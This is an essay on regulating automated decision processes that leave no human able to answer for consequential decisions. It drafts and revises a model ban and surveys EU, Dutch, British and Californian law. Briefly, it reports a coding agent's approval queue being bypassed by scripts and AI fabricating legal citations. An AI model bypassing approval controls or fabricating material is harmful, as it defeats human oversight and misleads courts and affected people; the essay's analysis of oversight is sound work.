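A ban on adopting an unaccountable design is the easiest to apply, because adoption has a date and usually leaves documents. But it would not cover the insurer whose doctor's workload grew in small steps from 60 files a day to 1,200, because the design was lawful when the insurer adopted it. A ban on continuing to use such a design would cover that insurer, but organisations would have to keep recalculating their workload and might break the law on the day a doctor resigns. Lawmakers would therefore need to give them some time to fix the problem.

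The rule has to apply to the design itself, because punishing staff who break procedures would not be enough. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that a responsibility vacuum can arise when everyone follows the procedure and the software works as designed.

A ban on *selling* is harder to justify, because a supplier often can't know how many doctors the buyer employs. But if the supplier's screen offers no way to refuse a draft, no buyer can comply. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) describes a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure that other people can carry out their own duties. Designers breach it if they make it impossible for a system's users to meet their obligations. On this basis, the seller would be responsible for leaving out a way to refuse drafts, and the buyer for employing too few doctors.

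Their main example is a model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to look for fraud in applications for childcare benefits. Civil servants examined the applications with the highest risk scores and could label them fraudulent, but they weren't given the reasons for the scores. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature. The civil servants could still read the applications, so the model's secrecy alone did not stop them from judging each one. A rule should depend more on whether a reviewer has the evidence to reach her own view than on whether reasons for the software's output can be given.

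Romanchuk and Bondar confine their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious damage if wrong, such as payments and software releases. The category of consequential decisions is similar but includes anything that seriously affects a person's safety, including the inflation of an airbag. Lawmakers could narrow the category to decisions that require a judgement of an individual's case, because only those entitle that person to an account of the decision, but they would then face arguments about what counts as a judgement.

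Lawmakers could also limit the rule to decisions that go against the person concerned. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that a company should need recent audit evidence for each kind of action before software may take it alone. In an illustrative record from a fraud-detection dataset, 6,643 audits found 85 errors. That was enough to let the software approve low-risk transactions but not to let it block any, and people still carried out 798 reviews for 3,267 transactions. An insurer could pay clear claims automatically and leave refusals to its doctors. But a decision that favours one person can hurt another, as when software releases a dangerous prisoner, and lawmakers who exempted all approvals would have to deal with such cases separately.

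### Who must answer, and at what level

If the rule only requires an organisation to answer for a decision, it prohibits almost nothing, since the insurer can always send a lawyer. Sattlegger and colleagues hold that organisations can't be morally responsible, although the people who represent them can be because of their role. If the rule requires a human to answer but not a named one, the insurer might comply without knowing which of its staff could answer, and the patient might never find that person. Requiring a named human solves this problem but gives the insurer a convenient scapegoat.

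Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises organisations whose roles carry more responsibility than control either to give those roles the authority, access, tools and time they lack, or to move the responsibility to whoever already has them. A rule could follow this advice by requiring the insurer to identify, for each refusal, a human who had that control, and to pay any penalty itself. The patient would then know whom to ask for reasons, and the doctor would not be penalised for her employer's staffing decisions.

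Lawmakers must also decide whether someone has to answer for each decision, for a batch or for the whole system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people *in* the loop, who approve each decision, people *on* the loop, who monitor the system and step in for exceptions, and people *over* the loop, who set objectives and review overall results. A person over the loop can cover any number of decisions but learns of harm to individuals late. The insurer would pay one salary for such a person, but 20 to have doctors judge every file. Someone who answered for a batch could hold back a day's denials, but if she had read only a sample, she would know no more about the rest than someone who answered for the whole system.

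### Compared with what?

A rule against designs that "remove" accountability implies that somebody was accountable before. If lawmakers compare a design with the process it replaced, an insurer whose doctors used to read every file would break the law by automating, while a new insurer that never employed doctors would not. An office whose paper files passed between thirty clerks, none of whom saw a whole case, could also automate, because nobody there had been accountable.

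Lawmakers could avoid this unfairness by prohibiting every design for which no human can answer, but that standard would close Matthias's cancer clinic, which has no expert to employ. They could instead compare the design with what the organisation could reasonably have done, as American courts already do for products.

New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, treats a design as defective if a reasonable safer design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must be practical and technically feasible. Jurors weigh its safety benefits against its drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness. The maker need not have chosen the best design, because several designs of the same product can be reasonably safe.

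This test suits unaccountable designs fairly well. The insurer could have hired more doctors or let some denials wait, without inventing anything. The clinic had no such alternative. The office of thirty clerks might have let one clerk see the whole file, so it can't defend its design by saying it has always worked that way.

But product law is concerned with injuries, not with the loss of an explanation. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the American judge Learned Hand's formula to AI. Under the formula, a defendant is at fault if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, which may include human oversight, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. With the figures invented earlier for liability, the insurer would be at fault for not hiring 19 more doctors if one denial in a hundred is wrong, but not if one in a thousand is, although the same number of files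 go unread in both cases. A ban would therefore have to treat the loss of an answerable human as something to avoid in itself.

Letting an organisation plead that it had no practical alternative also carries a risk. Under a simple version of the test, the department behind Robodebt could have defended itself by saying that it had too few officers to investigate every case.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the American Senate, offers a possible model. It would treat AI systems as products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. In the text on congress.wiki, a person suing over a defective design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". A ban on unaccountable designs needs a similar exception, because an organisation that can't decide a million cases accountably may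 have to decide fewer.

### What "foreseeably" requires

The proposed ban requires an organisation to foresee only that nobody will be able to answer for some decisions, not which decisions will be wrong or whether any will.

The narrowest standard, actual knowledge, is the fairest to managers, but an investigator may need years to prove what they knew, and the standard rewards managers who avoid finding out.

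Product law uses a broader standard. Under New Jersey's instructions, an injured person need not prove that the maker knew of the danger. Courts assume that it did and consider whether a maker with that knowledge was reasonably careful. They expect a maker to know what an expert in the field would know and to keep up with scientific advances. A maker that claims nobody could have known of the danger must prove it. An expert in claims processing would at least divide the number of files by the hours available to read them.

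*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) makes a related argument about lawyers who filed material that AI had made up and then blamed the "black box". If fabrication can be calculated from a system's architecture and the text people give it, it is a foreseeable engineering risk, not an accident. That argument depends on a particular theory of how language models fail, whereas the insurer can predict from a staff list alone that its doctor won't read most of her files.

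*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that opaque algorithms strain the law of negligence and defective design when they cause harm and nobody can identify a human error. A ban on workflow designs would be easier to apply because it would regulate mostly visible things, such as workloads, deadlines and what a reviewer can do on her screen.

Some failures are still hard to predict. If the insurer gives its doctors six minutes per file and they approve whatever the agent drafts anyway, it may not have expected this, since researchers don't yet know how independently professionals judge under good conditions. A better standard for such cases is *notice after deployment*, under which the insurer would be in breach only if it carried on after an audit, a run of complaints or one of its own doctors had revealed the problem. But the first patients would be harmed before the problem was discovered,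 and an insurer that could have predicted it with simple division shouldn't be allowed to wait for complaints. Notice should therefore supplement the expert standard, not replace it.

### Looking past the form

Once a ban exists, organisations will look for designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Tax authorities have long faced this problem. In a British case of 1936, Lord Tomlin held that anyone may arrange his affairs to pay less tax, even if the tax authorities do not appreciate his ingenuity. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2018), published by Britain's tax authority, HMRC, quotes older judgments like his to explain that Parliament has rejected their approach.

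Parliament did so in the Finance Act 2013, whose *General anti-abuse rule* applies if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement is "abusive", meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. Relevant circumstances include whether the substantive results fit the policy behind the tax rules, whether the arrangement contains contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a gap in the law.

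If the insurer's doctor began signing once for every 20 denials, a rule like this would probably apply, because bundling the denials is a contrived step that changes nothing for patients. Vague rules can also penalise honest people, so Parliament added protections for taxpayers. HMRC must prove that an arrangement is abusive, and must first obtain an independent panel's opinion. Evidence that HMRC had accepted an established practice can count in the taxpayer's favour.

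These protections make the anti-abuse rule hard to apply. If the insurer employed ten doctors at three minutes a file, the rule would not cover it, because somebody could reasonably think that this was enough. The rule also would not cover managers who added a useless signature in good faith, because they were not trying to avoid anything. Supporters of a ban should therefore copy the rule's focus on substantive results but not its requirement of a purpose.

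Lawmakers can also forbid a specific known trick. The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest online platforms. Its Article 13, which Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* reproduces, forbids a company to split up its services to stay below the Act's size thresholds. It also lets the European Commission demand the information it needs to check for this. A similar rule against splitting or bundling decisions would be easier for the insurer to follow than a general test of abuse, though it would not cover tricks nobody had thought of yet.

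### A model clause and six test cases

The following illustrative clause is not taken from any existing law. It uses the broad category of consequential decisions and the expert standard of foresight.

A first draft of the rule could read: "An organisation must not adopt, sell or continue to use an automated process if a competent designer would foresee that it will produce a consequential decision that no human has both the power to change and the time, information and skill to understand before it takes effect."

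A spam filter hides thousands of messages that nobody has read. Hardly any of them matter, but a competent designer would foresee that one will eventually contain a job offer with a deadline. On a strict reading of the clause, that single message puts the filter in breach. The clause should depend on what a process regularly does, since almost any process could have a serious effect once.

The draft rule would forbid airbags, because an airbag affects a person's safety, can't be reversed and inflates too quickly for a human to review the decision. The draft is too broad because it covers physical safety devices as well as judgements about people. A driver wants her airbag to work, and inflating it involves no judgement about her.

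The draft covers the insurer, as intended. It also covers the version with ten doctors, provided the official can show that an informed review takes six minutes.

If a programmer approves a *coding agent's* changes without reading them, whether the draft permits this depends on the software. It permits a change to a menu but forbids one to a program that calculates drug doses. Patients need that program to give the right dose, and a ban on unaccountable designs is an indirect way to ensure that, since a programmer could read and understand a change and still miss the fault. Safety rules that require careful testing would protect patients better.

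Jarmak ran an approval queue for a coding agent and found that missing components let scripts bypass it, so a rejection did not always stop the action. An organisation could still claim that such a queue meets the draft's requirement of a "power to change the decision", so the rule should say that the power has to work in practice.

A *trading system* places orders for a pension fund faster than anyone can follow, while a supervisor watches the totals and can press a stop switch. The draft forbids this system because bad trades can damage people's livelihoods and are hard to reverse, and the supervisor doesn't understand each trade beforehand. This seems too strict, since the fund owes its savers prudent management and someone can answer for the limits within which the system trades. But exempting any system with a stop switch would let the insurer carry on by installing one on a manager's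 desk. A switch gives control only if there is time to use it. Jarmak recommends recording how long intervention remains effective, which for a fast trading system may be less time than the supervisor needs to notice a problem.

The last case is an *all-human office*. Six clerks at a housing agency each score one part of an application for urgent housing, and a seventh adds up the scores and refuses anyone below 50. If the scores come from plain facts, such as the number of children, a published rule has decided the case and nobody needs to answer for a judgement. But suppose an applicant lost points for missing her rent, and a medical letter shows she was in hospital at the time. The clerk who scored her rent record never saw the letter, which a different clerk read, so no one can answer for the refusal. The draft permits this because the office isn't automated, but it would forbid the same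 arrangement if software did the scoring.

> **Revised clause**
>
> 1. An organisation must not adopt or continue to use a process that it knows, or a competent designer would know, regularly makes consequential decisions against people, where each decision depends on a judgement of the person's own case and no identifiable human can answer for it.
> 2. A human can answer for a decision if he or she has the relevant record, enough time and skill to form an independent view of it, and the practical power to decide otherwise. This must be so before the decision takes effect or, if a review can still undo the effects, promptly after the affected person asks for one.
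> 3. Compliance depends on what people can do in practice, whatever their job titles and however the organisation divides, bundles or labels its decisions.
> 4. There is no breach if the organisation proves that the process gives a very large benefit to the people it decides about, and that no practical arrangement with an answerable human could provide that benefit.
> 5. Nobody may sell a product for such a process if the product's design prevents the buyer from complying.

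| Case | First draft | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Forbidden on a strict reading | Allowed |
| Airbag | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Insurer with one doctor | Forbidden | Forbidden where a refusal can't wait; otherwise allowed only with a prompt review on request |
| Coding agent, changes approved unread | Forbidden for drug-dosing software | Allowed, subject to safety rules |
| Trading system with a stop switch | Forbidden | Allowed, subject to financial rules |
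| All-human office with divided tasks | Allowed | Forbidden unless someone can judge the whole case, in advance or on request |

The revision does not cover some dangerous designs, since a coding agent can break hospital software without judging anyone's case. Countries with weak safety rules may find that unacceptable. The word "regularly" will also cause disputes. The rule should excuse an insurer whose doctor falls ill for a day, but not one that gives its doctor 66 files every day when she has time for 60. Although paragraph 3 allows an official to ignore the label "plain fact", he will still need medical advice to tell which refusals involved a judgement.

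### The owner who reads 60 files

The insurer could respond to such a clause by no longer having a reviewer sign each denial. It might instead make its medical director the system owner, with the power to stop the agent, and have her fully review a random 60 of each day's 1,200 denials. Her work would then match the insurer's description of it, unlike the nominal reviewer's.

Assume that she recognises every error she sees. If a proportion *p* of the denials is wrong, and each file is in effect an independent draw, she finds at least one error in a day with probability

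1 − (1 − *p*)^60.

If 5% of denials are wrong, a reviewer who reads 60 files a day has a 95% chance of finding at least one error that day. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 45%, so she finds nothing on most days. A day without errors found is therefore weak evidence that the agent is accurate. Over five days, however, she reads 300 files and has a 95% chance of finding at least one error even at the lower rate.

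Her sample is much better for detecting a problem than for stopping it. At an error rate of 1%, the agent produces about 60 wrongful denials in those five days, and she can expect to read three of them. Those three would give her good reason to investigate, but about 57 other patients would already have received wrongful denials, and she wouldn't know which ones.

She might do better if she didn't choose files at random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) considers an AI system that attaches a confidence score to each decision. An auditor tries to review as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape below a set limit. The paper's guarantee that the limit holds makes no assumption about how errors are distributed, and applies even if they adapt to past audits. But the insurer couldn't insist on 60 files a day, because the number of reviews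 would depend on the limit and on how informative the scores were.

The choice of files matters as much as the director's skill. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, although its experiment did not test how well reviewers perform. If the director read only the files that the agent marked as doubtful, she would never see the mistakes it made in the others. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors of AI research to choose some work for its importance or for signs that nobody reviewed it, and some at random to follow trends. The director could divide her 60 files in the same way.

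However she chooses the patients' files, she will have read roughly one in twenty. For the other nineteen, she can describe the agent's record, her tests and her reasons for letting it run. Sattlegger and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Goodin, who holds that to see to it that something happens, a person must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. The director does all of this, but she knows about the process and has no view on whether any particular one of those nineteen patients needed the operation.

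Whether that is enough depends on who is asking. Lechterman borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron between *agent accountability*, which somebody with delegated power owes to the party that delegated it, and *forensic accountability*, which concerns responsibility for a particular event, such as an injury. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the medical director can give her employer, and perhaps a regulator, a full account of her work, but most patients would learn nothing from it about their own claims.

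Most opponents of a ban could accept her appointment. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves recommend appointing system owners. Himmelreich would say that she and the managers control the risk, and that this is enough to make them responsible. For Kiener, she would be one more person to question after a harm. Green could agree if the insurer had shown in advance that her reviews work and if a legitimate public process had approved the plan. Lobel would first want to know whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than doctors.

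Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would look at the size of the risk. If one denial in twenty is wrong and some of the wrong ones concern urgent operations, the agent surely poses more danger than morality allows, and the director would have to stop it. If one in ten thousand is wrong, they might accept the agent. Simpson and Müller's conditions for weapons would be stricter. The danger would have to be as low as technically feasible, and a check by 20 doctors could reduce it further.

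Anyone who accepts the four-step argument for a ban should reject the arrangement when a denial depends on medical judgement and takes effect before the patient can do anything about it. They can disagree about other cases. Some will insist that a doctor review every file, because patients who trust the denial letter never ask for a review. Others will accept a prompt review on request, which is what the revised clause requires.

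That compromise would cost the insurer far less than employing 20 doctors. Suppose that 120 of the 1,200 daily denials concern treatment that can't wait. Two doctors could read those in advance, working six hours each. If 60 of the other 1,080 patients ask for a review, a third doctor could handle their requests in six hours. The insurer would then need three doctors besides the director, and a fourth if requests rose above 60 a day.

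## What existing bans on machine-only decisions have done

Several laws already forbid part of what the revised clause would forbid. Most of them apply when software makes a decision about a person with little or no human involvement. The European Union's rule has applied since 2018, long enough for courts to have tested it. California's governor signed the newest of these laws on 30 September 2026.

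### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, an organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that people must still have safeguards in these cases, which may include the right to human intervention.

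The exceptions are wide. A lender can argue that it needs instant decisions to offer its contracts, and an applicant who needs the money will usually agree to whatever the form asks. Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data such as medical records, which an organisation may use in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. If the invented insurer operated in the EU and let its agent refuse claims without a doctor, it would probably need every patient's explicit consent.

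The insurer would say that Article 22 doesn't apply because a doctor signs each refusal, so its decisions are not "solely" automated. In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid the rule with a token human. Under the guidelines, the person who oversees a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. The insurer's doctor doesn't meet that standard for the 1,140 files she can't read. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and a regulator would have to find out about her workload before it could apply them.

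The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the rule took effect (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender had refused the applicant a loan after seeing a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision, because lenders make their own.

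The court disagreed, holding that the score itself is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", so it made no difference that people at the bank were involved. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

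This ruling helps supporters of a ban, because the court looked at what the human contributed rather than whether one was involved. Its test is weaker, because a bank employee who reads every application carefully may still agree with the score 98 times in 100, if low scores usually mean that people can't repay. Her record would look the same as that of a colleague who follows the score without reading anything. Programmers who approve 97% of a coding agent's requests could likewise be checking each one or none of them. A high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate whether people are judging for themselves, but it can't show whether they are.

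In a second case, in February 2025, the court considered what the affected person may learn. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. She can use such an explanation to find a mistake. But it describes how software processed her data, and it can be complete even if no person ever had a reason to refuse her. Kiener would call this explainability, not answerability.

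### The drivers in Amsterdam

Dutch courts have looked more closely at what the human did. Several Uber drivers sued in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged them, and Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had then investigated and made the decisions. In 2021 the district court accepted this and held that the decisions were not solely automated.

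The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. It expected Uber to show that its employees had really influenced the outcome, and concluded from Uber's evidence that their role had been little more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court went beyond account closures and gave drivers a right to information about automated scores that affected the work they received, such as one estimating the probability of fraud.

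The two courts heard much the same account of the team in Kraków but differed, mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The burden of proof matters for any ban. If the person affected has to prove that the reviewer did nothing, the organisation will nearly always win, because a driver can't see what happened in an office in another country and a patient can't see how many files the insurer's doctor signed that day.

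The result for the drivers was modest. They went to court in 2020 and were still trying to get the information three years later. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, a large sum for two people but a small one for Uber, because it had not given two of the drivers the information the appeal court required. The rulings are evidence that judges can recognise when a human's role is only nominal, if they have the facts. It is harder to know whether other companies have since given their reviewers more to do, because they could also have responded by keeping better records of the same brief checks.

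### Looser rules in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the article remains in force in the EU, but that the UK has replaced its own version with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. UK organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and give them access to a human. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

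The new articles do make the word "solely" clearer. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. A minister can add detail by regulation. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had already read the former Article 22 similarly. Under its older guidance, a process is not solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the machine's result before applying it to the individual. The insurer's doctor does neither for most of her files, so a British court could find that those refusals had no meaningful human involvement.

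Britain has thus adopted a better test of human involvement but a weaker rule. An organisation may now lawfully make decisions without a human reviewer if they don't use sensitive data and it offers a review afterwards, so it has little reason left to pretend that someone reviewed them. That may be more honest than having a person sign off without thinking. It also resembles the compromise in the revised clause, which accepts a prompt review on request where the review can still undo the effects. But the British rules also allow later review where the effects can't be undone, so people may get a human review only after the harm has happened.

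The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would become a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could also rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. It is currently debatable whether automation is "necessary" for a contract when a person could do the work, and the proposal would settle this in the organisation's favour. For many commercial decisions, the insurer would no longer need to argue that 20 doctors are expensive, because it wouldn't matter whether it could have employed them. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states would both have to agree to the proposal.

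### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), deals only with discipline and dismissal at work and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers "automated decision systems", meaning computational processes that issue a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion in ways that materially affect people. It excludes spam filters, calculators and databases, which avoids one problem in the first draft of the model clause.

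An employer may not "rely solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. If the human can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice stating that it relied primarily on a system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact for more information. If the employee asks, the employer must also provide a meaningful description of the employee's own data that the system used.

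The rule gives the reviewer real authority, because the employer is bound by her conclusion that an output is wrong. It does much less to ensure that she can review cases properly, since no provision sets a minimum time for each case, requires any training or limits her caseload. Like the insurer's doctor, she could refuse any draft but would be unable to read most of them.

The reviewer may also have little to check the output against. The statute lets her corroborate it with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or with other information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews with witnesses, so an employer can rely on the first alone. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes a software developer in California whose employer's system dismissed him because of an error in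 its data. The system locked him out of the office and his workstation without any human involvement, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company corrected the mistake. A reviewer who checked the dismissal against the same faulty data might well have confirmed it, whereas a phone call to his manager would probably have exposed the error.

Checking a system against its own data would still reveal a score that the software had calculated wrongly or that belonged to another employee with the same name. It also means somebody has seen the evidence and can say what it contained. But the employee may meet someone else, because the notice only has to name "a human" to contact, who may have had no part in the decision.

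Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would have required more of the reviewer, who would have had to review the output and compile other information relevant to the decision, "if any". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on employers using even innocuous tools and to a limit on the use of customer ratings, but not to the human review.

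McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026. In April, the bill would have required an employer to investigate whenever it used an output to assist with a decision, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis for the Senate's privacy committee. By June, the bill still required an "independent investigation", but only if the employer relied primarily on the output. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) records eight rounds of amendments, four of them after the first June hearing on that wording.

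| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in early June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate, if need be with the system's own data |
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Yes | No | No |
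| Customer ratings as the main input | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Access to data | A copy of 12 months of data | A copy of 12 months of data | A description of the data |
| Workers' own right to sue | No | Yes | No |

The bill's opponents, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, had told legislators that any misstep would lead to costly litigation even for the smallest employers. They also said they understood the concern about dismissals based solely on automated tools and thought the bill should be tailored to those. The narrowed bill roughly matches that request. The narrowing hurts the people most exposed to automated management, because SB 947 doesn't protect drivers who work through an app as contractors, like those in Amsterdam.

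Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the statute doesn't define, as the National Law Review observes. An employer whose software recommends a dismissal can say that a manager also considered the employee's attitude, so the software was only one factor. If that argument holds, the employer owes no corroboration, notice or description of the data. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, described the bill as requiring oversight when employers use these systems "to assist" in such decisions, which is much more than the statute requires.

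One provision reduces the problem. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam appeal judges placed the burden of proof the same way. But the provision refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the statute refers to discipline and termination. Platforms "deactivate" contractors' accounts, and the word seems to be left over from a draft that covered contractors. An employer accused over a dismissal may therefore argue that the burden of proof never shifts to it.

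The burden also shifts only after somebody complains, and an employee who never receives a notice may not suspect that software was involved. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Workers can't sue under it directly, although the National Law Review predicts that some will try under another Californian statute, which lets employees enforce the labour code on the state's behalf. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would pay for about eight hours of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. Prosecutors may also seek injunctions and punitive damages. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The law also exempts certain aviation and defence work under federal rules.

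### Doctors, lawyers and arbitrators

California's AB 1979, signed on the same day, was narrowed in a similar way. The March 2026 version would have barred clinics and hospitals from using AI for any activity that requires a health professional's judgement, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records that a version forbidding AI to "replace" professional judgement met significant opposition. The April draft instead prohibited basing clinical decisions solely on a system's output and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision.

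By July, according to a second *Legislative Analysis* by the Medical Board of California (2026), the duty had changed to taking "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement. The statute in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) keeps that wording. It also bars these organisations from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, and it omits the April draft's civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

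The change from exercising judgement to retaining the ability to do so weakened the bill, since a professional can keep an ability that she never uses. But the new wording is closer in one respect to a ban on unaccountable designs, because it makes the organisation responsible for the conditions under which people work. A nurse with 18 seconds for each alert has arguably lost the ability to judge independently, whatever her formal role. A court could therefore read the statute as requiring adequate time, though a busy hospital could easily argue that it had taken "reasonable steps".

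The bill's author, Mia Bonta, had doubts about relying on a human. The Medical Board quotes her citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. Neither draft would have prevented that. The clinicians presumably could judge for themselves, and people can follow a machine's bad advice and still believe they have used their own judgment.

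AB 1979 doesn't apply to insurers, but an earlier Californian statute, SB 1120 of 2024, does, and it closely fits the invented insurer's case. Only a licensed and competent professional, not software, may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The insurer's doctor is licensed and competent, but she doesn't consider the history in most of her files. In California the design would therefore break the law about 1,140 times a day, though this would be hard to prove.

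The rules for lawyers are stricter. Under SB 574, also signed on 30 September and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a lawyer may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. The statute doesn't define delegation, and many lawyers will disagree about whether asking a program to draft a contract counts. A much clearer companion rule requires a lawyer responsible for a court filing to personally verify every citation in it.

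This is the easiest of the Californian rules to apply. It makes a specific person responsible for a definite act, and a judge can test compliance by looking up the case. It also indirectly limits how many citations a lawyer can file, because the lawyer has to check each one. But the lawyer is mostly checking facts, such as whether the case exists and supports the point, while a reviewer deciding whether a patient needs an operation has to use judgment and can't comply by looking something up.

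Arbitrators, who decide private disputes in place of a judge, may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to a generative AI tool. The ban has no exception for consent or for partly automated decisions. An arbitrator who has such a tool summarise 5,000 pages of evidence may be in breach, since choosing what to leave out is part of deciding. The legislature could be this strict because parties pay arbitrators for their judgement and an arbitrator handles only a few cases at a time. An employer with thousands of workers would have fought the same wording much harder.

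### Platform workers and weapons

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects the people SB 947 leaves out. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, whether that person is an employee or self-employed. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. The platform must also give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks.

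The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems effectively. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

If these rules had applied to Uber in 2020, the drivers' lawyers could have asked how many people worked in Kraków and how many alerts they handled. The staffing rule is the closest these laws come to Romanchuk and Bondar's workload ratio, but it sets no number, so national inspectors will have to decide how many reviewers are enough. Nobody knows yet whether it works. A country could also copy the directive into its own law without giving any agency the staff to check compliance. The EU's AI Act separately requires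 human oversight of high-risk systems.

Diplomats have been trying for over a decade to agree on similar limits for autonomous weapons, in a group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Their draft texts call for human judgement and control suited to the context, which could allow a weapon to pick its own targets within limits a commander has set. The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but its resolutions on such matters aren't binding. The treaty's next review conference, due in November 2026, is to consider the group's work.

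A US Defense Department directive for the country's own forces requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement applies before a weapon is used, and it doesn't require a human to approve each shot. A government can therefore regulate design directly. But "appropriate" is even vaguer than "primarily", and the department that must follow the directive also interprets it.

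### One decision or the whole process

Except for the directive on platform work and, to some extent, AB 1979, the civilian laws regulate single decisions according to what a human contributed to each. But whether a design leaves no one accountable depends on the whole process. The insurer's doctor could give a good account of any one of her 1,200 files if it were her only one. The patient gets no such account because the doctor has 1,199 other files, and the patient's file doesn't show them.

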